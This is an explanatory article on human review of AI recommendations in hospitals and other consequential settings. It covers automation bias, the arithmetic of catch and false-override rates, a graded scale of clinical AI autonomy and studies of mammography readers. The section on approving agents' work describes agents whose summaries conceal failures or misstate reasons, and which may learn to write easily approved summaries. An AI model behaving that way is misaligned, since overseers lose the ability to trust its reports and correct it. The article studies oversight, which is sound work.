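# Human review between AI recommendations and consequential decisions: what it requires and where it fails

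## What a human control layer is and when it reduces errors

Hospitals, insurers and government agencies use software to recommend decisions about people, such as which patient can go home, which claim to refuse or which family a social worker should visit. Because the software makes mistakes, a common safeguard is to have a person review its recommendations before anyone acts on them. A human control layer consists of the people, rules and records that stand between a system's recommendation and the resulting action, with the power to change or stop that action. Regulators and researchers more often use the term "human oversight", which is broader and has its own definition in European law.

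Suppose a man is recovering from pneumonia on a hospital ward. Overnight, a prediction model uses his blood results, oxygen levels, age and past admissions to estimate a 4% risk that he will return within 30 days, and marks him as suitable for discharge. In the morning, a doctor sees the score in his record. She also knows that he gets breathless crossing the room and lives alone up three flights of stairs, which the model had no data on. She can sign the recommendation, in which case a nurse arranges the discharge, or reject it and enter her reason, in which case he stays another night.

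The doctor here is the reviewer, the person who must accept, change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. Her rejection is an override. The control layer also includes the rule that no patient leaves without her signature, because otherwise the nurse could act on the score directly. The log of reasons is part of the layer too, since without it nobody would learn that the model keeps missing breathless patients who live alone.

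*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the reviewer's work into four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In its radiology example, a radiologist notices a wrong output from an AI tool, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. This can protect that patient, but preventing the same error from recurring falls to a clinical safety officer, who looks for patterns across many patients, and a committee, which can restrict the tool to certain groups.

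The discharge decision has a human in the loop, which means that no action follows until a person approves that case. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The same hospital might let software reorder its physiotherapy queue while a senior nurse monitors a dashboard. This saves a great deal of labour, but the nurse can intervene only if she notices that something is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a person on the loop needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. It recommends keeping a human in the loop for decisions above a certain value and for vulnerable people.

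### Why reviewers miss errors

Doubts about this arrangement are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that the designers regarded the operator as unreliable, yet left the operator every task they could not work out how to automate.

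Bainbridge gives several reasons why people monitor automated systems poorly. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not help much, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be an inexperienced one when the process fails and needs better handling than usual. Nor can the operator check the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant installed it to decide faster, and on more factors, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most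 spending on operator training.

Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the ward. The doctor has minutes rather than seconds, and she examines patients every day. More importantly, she has evidence of her own, such as having seen the patient cross the room. The task is impossible for a reviewer who can only repeat the computer's calculation, and less well. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies in full where reviewers have only the system's output.

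The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later measured the problem in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, 100 events in all. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions, and the other half had only the instruments. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right. For six events the aid gave no prompt, and for six others it gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments.

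Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, staff fail to examine a patient who is getting worse because no alert has appeared. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as when a clinician sends a breathless man home because the system recommended discharge.

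A reviewer's professed scepticism about an automated aid is poor evidence that the reviewer checks it. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 81%. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes similar behaviour among airline pilots in a separate simulation. Virtually all of them shut down an engine on a false fire message, then answered on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

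In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, warning some participants about automation bias, and printing "Verify" beside the aid's instructions for others. None of these had a significant effect on errors of omission. The participants were students pressing buttons while busy steering, so the percentages should not be applied to doctors or claims officers. Automation bias has also been found well outside aviation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies.

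Automation complacency means paying less attention to a system that one assumes is working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what people decide rather than how closely they watch. The two overlap when a person misses a problem because they weren't looking.

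Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they liken to complacency, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence they could easily check. In the strong form, people know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. More time to look can help with the weak form but may do nothing for the strong one. Their definition also requires that contrary evidence be available and that people have a realistic chance to use it. A clerk who approves hundreds of cases an hour because the employer demands it is therefore not showing automation bias, and the fault lies with the employer.

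Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People who have seen an algorithm err may discount or override its advice even when it demonstrably outperforms them. Both tendencies can occur in the same control layer, with one reviewer approving wrong recommendations while another rejects sound ones.

### The arithmetic of review

How much these failings matter depends on the system's error rate, *e*. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a right decision, and automation bias lowers it. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision, and algorithm aversion raises it.

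Before review, a share *e* of all decisions would be wrong. The reviewer repairs some of these and leaves *e*(1 − *d*). The remaining 1 − *e* of recommendations were right, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of them. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is smaller than *e* only if

*e* · *d* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

To reduce errors, a reviewer must correct more decisions than they spoil. A hypothetical reviewer of 1,000 recommendations might catch 40% of the errors and wrongly override 3% of the sound recommendations. Measured catch rates for radiologists and other physicians vary with the task.

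| Per 1,000 recommendations | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 20 | 80 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 30 | 120 |
| New errors from false overrides | 28.5 | 24 |
| Errors after review | 58.5 | 144 |

The same reviewer, working equally well, increases errors in the first column and reduces them in the second. The reviewer breaks even when the system errs in about 7% of cases. As the system improves, the reviewer has to be much more accurate to reduce errors overall. If the system errs once in 100 cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors must wrongly override fewer than about one in 250 sound recommendations.

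The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, which makes review look more effective than it is. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that vigilance tends to fall when errors are rare, so the catch rate probably drops as the system improves. The two rates also tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues treat spotting system errors as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who acts on weaker cues will catch more errors but also spoil more good recommendations. Improving review therefore requires better evidence, or more skill in reading it, rather than an instruction to override more readily.

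Review therefore looks most useful where the system is worst, but 144 errors in 1,000 after review is still a bad service. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) states that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until someone has fixed it. The checklist also suggests tracking how often staff detect errors and how often they override. The override rate means little without the detection rate, because it does not show how many overrides were correct. In the 5% column the reviewer overrides 48.5 recommendations, and only 41% of those overrides are correct, compared with 77% in the 20% column.

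Errors are seldom equally harmful, though the calculations so far treat them as if they were. Suppose that all 1,000 recommendations are to discharge a patient. A missed error then sends home someone who is still ill, while a false override keeps a healthy person in hospital for an extra night. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false override, the 5% system does 250 units of harm without review (50 × 5) and 178.5 with it (30 × 5 + 28.5). Review reduces the total harm here even though it increases the number of errors, and it does so whenever a missed error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false override.

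Review can also increase total harm while reducing the number of errors. Suppose the 1,000 recommendations are to keep the patient in hospital, and 20% are wrong. The system's errors now cause needless nights in hospital, and the reviewer's false overrides send ill people home. If sending an ill person home still counts as five times as harmful as a needless night, review raises the harm from 200 units to 240, although it reduces the number of errors from 200 to 144. Anyone designing the layer has to decide which mistake is worse before asking whether review works.

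### Two tests of success

The formula tests whether the human and the system together do better than the system alone. This is the natural test for an organisation that could let the software decide without review. A patient may care more about how the reviewed system compares with the doctor who would have decided if the hospital had never bought the software. The second test therefore uses the unaided baseline, which is how well the same people decide without the system, and requires that they do no worse with the system.

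A control layer can pass one test and fail the other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model since superseded, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians passed the second test because they did no worse with the tool than without it, but they failed the first because they scored 16 points below the model alone.

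The cockpit experiment passes both tests, one of them barely. Over 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68, while the aid itself was right on 88. Skitka's averages are detailed enough to use in the formula. The students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors, a catch rate of 47%, but went wrong on about 5 of the 88 events where the aid was right, or 5.6%. Some of those failures were presumably missed button presses rather than decisions to disagree, so 5.6% is only a rough false override rate. The students' corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out, so their monitoring improved on the aid by less than one event in 100.

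The good overall score also obscures poor results on some events. When the aid gave no prompt, people who had it missed far more events than people who had never had it. Similarly, a hospital could report that its doctors do better on average with a discharge score, even though patients with an unusual condition do worse than before. The second test should therefore be run separately on the cases where the system is weak.

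Gaube and colleagues set a stricter test, which they call synergy, where the human and system together must do better than either alone. Some would keep a reviewer even where the arrangement fails the first test. Bainbridge noted that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, however efficient they are. That is a reason to include a person, but it doesn't ensure that the person will catch errors. Gaube and colleagues also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

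### What the layer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) describes the research on whether oversight helps as mixed. Much of the variation plausibly comes from the conditions reviewers work under, and six of these conditions recur in the literature.

1. Reviewers need information about the case beyond the recommendation itself, early enough to use it, because a score on its own gives them nothing to check it against.
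2. They need the competence to make the decision unaided and to recognise how this particular system fails, which is why the EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of staff without the software.
3. They need time to look properly at each case, and so a limit on how many cases they handle in a shift.
4. They need the authority to change the outcome in practice as well as on paper, unlike the Polish job-centre advisers in one EDPS example, who could formally override a profiling algorithm but sometimes had managers who discouraged or forbade it.
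5. They need an incentive to disagree, or at least no penalty for it, since going along with an AI's suggestion can take much less effort than building a well-founded objection, a problem that occupied researchers at a 2025 seminar on oversight, according to the German science news service idw.
6. The organisation needs a record of every acceptance and override, and of what happened to the person afterwards, or it will have no way to estimate *d* and *f*.

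## A proposal for hospitals that grades what clinical AI may do

The discharge score in the pneumonia case only estimated a risk. Newer hospital software can also fill in the discharge order, message the patient and book the follow-up visit, so hospitals have to decide which of these steps a person must approve. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as systems become more autonomous, or what level of review remains meaningful.

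In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (2026), medical informatics researchers Jialin Liu and Siru Liu propose a five-level scale, from software that only informs to software that manages care by itself. The scale is conceptual. Liu and Liu apply it to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios to show how the grading works, and they say independent researchers still have to evaluate it.

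### Five levels and two boundaries

The examples in the table are invented. They follow one patient whose blood potassium is low.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software charts the patient's potassium results. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests a potassium supplement, and the doctor writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the order, which goes to the pharmacy only if the doctor approves it. |
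| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It places the order itself, provided the dose is small and the kidneys work normally. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's potassium for a week, changing doses and test times as results arrive. |

Liu and Liu grade each action within a particular task and workflow, so one product can have several grades. The same software might need approval to order potassium (A2) but not to rebook a blood test (A3). The grade depends mainly on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person must authorise each case.

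Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2, software prepares orders that are ready to go, and they require explicit, informed authorisation of each case before release. The boundary matters because writing an order is itself a check. At A1, a doctor who agrees about the potassium still has to choose a dose, and may notice the patient's failing kidneys while looking up the right one. At A2, the dose is already filled in and approval takes one click, so a wrong suggestion can reach the patient more easily even though the software is just as accurate. A doctor who sees the finished order without the kidney results knows too little to give informed authorisation.

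The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Software past this boundary may act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. Somebody has still made a decision, but it covers a whole class of patients and was perhaps made months earlier. The human is no longer in the loop, and whether anyone is on the loop depends on what staff can see the software doing and what they can stop.

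Utah may soon write a similar distinction into law. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language for a law on clinical AI, which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted in November 2026. Under the draft, an assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system may act first and have the provider review the action afterwards, as long as it follows an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses and treatment decisions, including prescriptions, without meaningful review. Under the draft, review is meaningful only when a licensed provider has examined what the system produced for that one patient, and has done so before the patient receives it. Approving a list of 40 repeat prescriptions at once would be unlikely to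 meet that definition.

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue for letting AI act alone on a defined subset of patients, which would cross the delegation boundary. Removing review would reduce errors wherever the system is so accurate that reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected. A hospital would first need to measure how often reviewers do each in that subset. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital could keep an action at A1 or A2 indefinitely.

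### How a hospital grants authority and takes it back

A nurse's or pharmacist's scope of practice sets out what that person may do. Liu and Liu adapt the idea into an automation scope of practice, which records what a system may do and under which conditions. They had already sketched one with Pan in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026). In that version, a hospital splits each workflow into separate tasks and grades each task by its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the decision depends on knowing the patient.

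Under Pan and colleagues' rubric, software may draft a clinical note for the doctor to correct, or book routine follow-up visits according to preset rules. It may flag a drug interaction, but a clinician has to check the patient's history and accept or reject the warning. For final diagnoses, chemotherapy doses and decisions to withhold urgent care, the software may offer only information or options. A task moves to stricter review when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or an error would be hard to reverse. Pan and colleagues make the hospital mainly responsible for detecting bias, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time can seldom spot it.

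The autonomy safety case justifies what the scope of practice allows a system to do. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Liu and Liu's version ties a system's authority to evidence from its own deployment and states the risks that remain. General test scores would be a poor substitute for that evidence. A separate paper on agents that manage care over long periods, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026), cites a benchmark on which agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored 32% to 88% on the quality of their triage.

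*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* describes a hospital oversight body with clinical, data-science, safety, privacy and legal expertise. Before a system launches, the body approves its intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses and the measures that staff will monitor. Each system also has a named clinical owner. The body should review the system again when there is a new software version, a new device or a change in the patient population.

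An AI system keeps its authority to take an action only while the conditions behind that authority hold. When they fail, under Liu and Liu's scale, the hospital should withhold the action, move it down a level or suspend it. Their paper on long-running agents describes a case where this is hard to do. A patient takes warfarin, an anticoagulant that requires regular blood tests, and is travelling when the next test is due. An agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may have removed the only reminder, and nobody is now responsible for making sure the test happens.

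Under Liu and Liu's rules, the missed test would stay on a ledger with a deadline and a named owner. A separate program, which the agent could not alter, would monitor the deadline. If time were running short and nobody had confirmed the test, the program would restrict the agent's permissions so that the agent could still contact the patient but could not postpone the test again or change the dose. Acknowledging the alert would not complete the handover to a clinician, who would also have to work out what had happened and accept responsibility for the test. Even after an improved reading, the agent would regain its authority only if a person explicitly decided to restore it, for a defined scope and period.

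The warfarin case also shows why Liu and Liu separate reversibility from recoverability. An action is reversible if someone can undo it, and a patient's care is recoverable if staff can still bring it back to an acceptable course. Rescheduling a test is easy to reverse, but it may leave the patient in danger if nobody notices in time. Surgery is irreversible, yet a patient can often recover from a complication if staff are watching for it. Recovery depends on the patient's body, whether staff can reach the patient in time, and whether they have reliable information. Liu and Liu do not let strength in one of these areas offset a dangerous gap in another.

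### When the software moves something

Errors do harm faster when software controls a machine. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a machine must be competent before it may act on a patient, but that the hospital should limit the machine's authority according to how well staff could recover from a plausible failure. They ask whether staff could detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences have a limit.

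Liu and Liu illustrate the test with a machine that repositions a patient. Suppose the patient has a breathing tube. Staff would need to detect that the tube had snagged and stop the motor before the tube came out. If it did come out, someone nearby would need the skill and equipment to replace it. A limit on the machine's force and range would prevent worse injuries. If the machine fails on any of these points, the hospital must restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise it. Liu and Liu want human control placed where intervention can still change the outcome, so a nurse with a stop button in another room would add very little.

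### What an ethics check adds

An accuracy check compares predictions with what happened. It can show that about 70% of the patients a model gave a 70% chance of survival did survive, but not whether the hospital should rank patients by survival at all. An ethics check examines the goal, who bears the burden, and what the patient wants.

A model can predict accurately but serve the wrong goal. An American care-management algorithm, for example, predicted costs when the aim was to find patients with the greatest health needs. Similarly, an intensive care model that ranks patients by their chance of surviving if admitted would favour people who would probably survive on an ordinary ward. How much admission improves a patient's chance of survival is a better guide to who needs the bed, but it doesn't settle whether to prioritise saving more lives or more years of life.

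When two patients need the same bed and the screen shows only the one recommended for admission, the reviewer cannot weigh what the other would lose. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that hospitals publish the purpose of each consequential system, the trade-offs they have accepted and how people can challenge a decision. Patients could then object to a rule before a hospital uses it to deny one of them a bed.

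Finally, a patient may not want a treatment that is medically sound. Pan and colleagues leave the final decision in such cases to the patient. Liu and Liu similarly hold that a clinician's approval of an agent's continued role does not replace the patient's authorisation, and that a patient's willingness does not show that the arrangement is safe.

Philosophers have treated questions like these as part of what control means. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a soldier might press a button without really understanding the target. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account that set two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires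 someone involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, a signature does not create control. The arrangement fails the tracking condition if a patient's refusal of treatment cannot change a recommendation and the doctor who signs it cannot learn of the refusal. The account also does not require a person to approve every action, so an A3 system could be under meaningful human control if its limits reflected the right reasons and somebody understood those limits and was accountable for them. The account is less helpful when the relevant people disagree. A hospital manager, a doctor and two patients may all have good reasons, and a system cannot follow all of them.

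### An invented example: one intensive-care bed

*The following case, including its numbers, is an illustration.*

At 2 a.m. a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it: a 74-year-old woman with pneumonia and a 46-year-old man with an inflamed pancreas. Software estimates that intensive care would raise the woman's chance of survival from 55% to 75%, and the man's from 78% to 90%. It ranks the woman first because she would gain 20 percentage points and he would gain 12.

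Before launch, the governance committee chose to count lives saved, and it published its reasons. Over 100 such nights, giving the bed to patients like the woman would save about eight more lives than giving it to patients like the man. If the committee had counted years of life instead, the man would have ranked first. If the woman could expect 10 more years and the man 30, admission would gain her 2 years on average (20% of 10) and him 3.6 (12% of 30). The committee also set the software at A1, because giving a bed to one patient withholds it from another. At that level, the software may rank the patients, but a doctor has to write the transfer order.

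That night, every reading is current and every estimate is sound. But according to a note from her last admission, the woman does not want a ventilator, and the 75% estimate assumes that she will have one. The ward doctor wakes her and asks. She understands the choice and confirms it. Without ventilation, intensive care would raise her chance of survival by only 5 points, to 60%. The consultant gives the bed to the man. The woman gets oxygen on the ward, a review every two hours and a promise that she can change her mind.

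| Who | What they check | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Governance committee, before launch | Whether the goal is right and the estimates hold up in local patients | Its reasons, the trade-off it accepted and the approved software version |
| Ward nurse | Whether the readings are recent and belong to the right patient | The time and source of each reading |
| Ward doctor | What the woman wants and whether she understands the choice | Her answer and the explanation she received |
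| Intensive-care consultant | What each patient would gain or lose, and whether another bed could be freed | The recommendation, the override and the reason |
| Second consultant | Whether the decision is sound, since an error could be fatal | Agreement or dissent |
| Clinical safety officer, that month | What happened to both patients, and whether the software has missed other refusals | The pattern and what the committee did about it |

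If the review had covered only accuracy, the woman would have gone to intensive care. The safety officer later finds that the software missed written refusals in four of 30 cases. The committee moves the software down to A0, where it shows the estimates without ranking patients, until the developer adds a field for patients' refusals.

### Who is responsible when the doctor disagrees

The consultant in this example had a colleague to ask and a committee to support her, but many doctors have neither. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care.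 Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If the doctor overrides the flag and the tool is right, the patient suffers and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

The endocrinologist in this example is well placed to catch the error, having examined the patient and formed an independent opinion. Even so, ordering the biopsy is safer for the doctor, whether or not it helps the patient. Training people to notice automation bias would not solve this, because the doctor has already noticed the disagreement. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* raises a related problem with software that drafts notes from consultations. Clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully write, and for omissions that are hard to spot by reading it.

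Defenders of the graded approach can reply that each party should be responsible for what it controls. Pan and colleagues hold doctors responsible for judging the individual case, hospitals for testing and monitoring the software locally, and developers for its design and for managing its known limitations. They also want a set procedure for when doctor and software disagree, so that the endocrinologist would not have to defend the decision alone. But a hospital policy does not bind a court, and Liu and Liu acknowledge that naming someone as the owner of a task does not establish legal liability. Utah's draft may protect doctors more, because according to Nonalgorithmic it would treat the company behind a system as a provider and leave it open to malpractice claims.

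Toro-Tobon and colleagues also complain that clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention. Liu and Liu's paper on long-running agents proposes a way to address this. A hospital would have to compare the supervision an agent needs with its available clinical staff. If there were too few staff, it would have to add supervisors or delegate less to the agent, and could not simply reduce the alerts.

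### Approving what an agent has prepared

At A2, safety depends heavily on the approval step. Software developers already work this way with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask for permission as they go. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these requests are a weak safeguard because users see so many that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

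Even an attentive user will find it hard to judge a single step, because they have to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what the step could set off later. That information is scattered through long records of reasoning and tool use, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. The agent's own summary is quicker to read, but it may conceal a failure or misstate the reasons for an action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

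The same thing could happen with a prescription. Suppose an agent reads a patient's old letters, wrongly concludes that a recorded penicillin allergy was a clerical error, and leaves it out of the summary. It then prepares an order for a penicillin. A doctor who checks the order against the summary will find nothing wrong, because the agent made its mistake several steps before the doctor had anything to approve.

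Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how often users approve these requests. Even a high approval rate would be ambiguous, because the user might be inattentive or the agent might usually be right. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the user catches, which would help show which is true. They also warn that careless approvals could make agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success during training, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

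They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from software development. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan unfolds. This explains why approving an agent's actions is harder, but it does not prove that people cannot learn to do it.

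If people can carefully review only a limited number of requests, a hospital should choose those requests deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends placing human decisions according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes a hospital version in which an agent prepares low-risk routine work for clinicians to review, and the software deliberately slows people down before high-risk steps. People can also exercise some control before the agent starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers set limits on their agents and drafted plans with them before handing over the work, although one participant complained that the agent sometimes went off "on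 a tangent" anyway. A hospital's scope of practice also sets limits in advance, and it too must be enforced by controls that the agent cannot bypass.

These arguments are reasons to move some harmless actions from A2 to A3. A doctor who no longer has to approve every rebooked blood test can give more attention to prescriptions. But nobody then checks the rebooked tests in advance, so the hospital has to find out afterwards whether they are going wrong.

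### Monitoring after launch

Published studies give little sign that hospitals do this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, so the figure is hard to check. The headline also overstates the finding, because a hospital may monitor its software without mentioning it in a paper.

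*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies, none of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode the AI's recommendations. Nobody could therefore calculate a catch rate or a false override rate from the published results. Only two studies planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and they relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects or on standard questionnaires. Those two and one other that reported harms found no severe adverse events attributable to the AI. That is mildly reassuring, but these methods could easily miss a patient whose diagnosis came late because a doctor trusted the software.

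Regulatory clearance does not fill the gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only three of the 1,357 devices had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

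Liu and Liu's proposals would require hospitals to collect much of the missing evidence, but the proposals also need evidence. Evaluators would have to find out whether different people assign the same action to the same one of the five levels, how much work using the levels creates and whether it affects care. Liu and Liu say their rules for long-running agents should reduce missed escalations, unsafe continuation and difficult handovers more than existing safeguards do, without an unacceptable increase in false alarms or workload. If large enough studies find no such benefit, they say, the framework or the way hospitals apply it needs reassessment.

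## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Breast screening is an unusually good setting for measuring how well people review AI, because a biopsy or a later scan usually shows whether a woman had cancer. A radiologist reads each screening mammogram, an X-ray of a woman who usually has no symptoms, and either clears her or recalls her for more tests. An AI's mistake may lead the radiologist to recall a healthy woman whose breast it wrongly marked (an error of commission) or to clear a woman whose tumour it left unmarked (an error of omission).

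### An experiment with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists would follow wrong advice. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had planned which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

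Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next for the patient. Categories 1 and 2 mean the breast looks normal or has only benign findings, category 3 is uncertain, and categories 4 and 5 suggest cancer.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
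| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column is this reference's own calculation, which puts the published averages into the review formula. Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 make the system's error rate 30%. Inexperienced readers had a catch rate of 19.8%. They went wrong on 20.3% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion, which is their false override rate. Their error rate after review is therefore

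0.30 × (1 − 0.198) + 0.70 × 0.203 = 0.383

Accepting every AI suggestion without review would have produced a 30% error rate. Inexperienced and moderately experienced readers had higher error rates than that, and very experienced readers had a rate about one percentage point lower. If very experienced readers continued to err at the same rates when the AI was right and when it was wrong, their review would add errors whenever the AI erred in fewer than 28% of cases.

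The formula is strict here because it counts every wrong category as an error, even when the mistake makes no difference to the patient, such as choosing category 2 when the answer is 1. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, accepts any answer in the right group: benign, intermediate or malignant. Dratsch's readers would probably have had a lower false override rate under that scoring.

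The experiment also had no comparison group of radiologists working without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Some readers might have misjudged the 12 mammograms anyway, especially the inexperienced group, who had been reading mammograms for an average of five months. That group rated the supposed AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Sánchez adds that nothing was at stake for patients and that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

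*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a similar study of brain scans, did include an unaided baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. This supports Dratsch's finding that wrong advice misleads inexperienced readers most, but with only three readers at each experience level, the study cannot show that very experienced readers are unaffected.

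### The Swedish screening trial

In an editorial on the Dratsch experiment, the radiologist Pascal Baltzer suggested running AI in the background as a triage system, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). The Swedish MASAI trial had already recruited about 106,000 women to test a form of AI triage.

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial that randomly assigned half the women to this double reading and half to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The table covers the first 40,000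 or so women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

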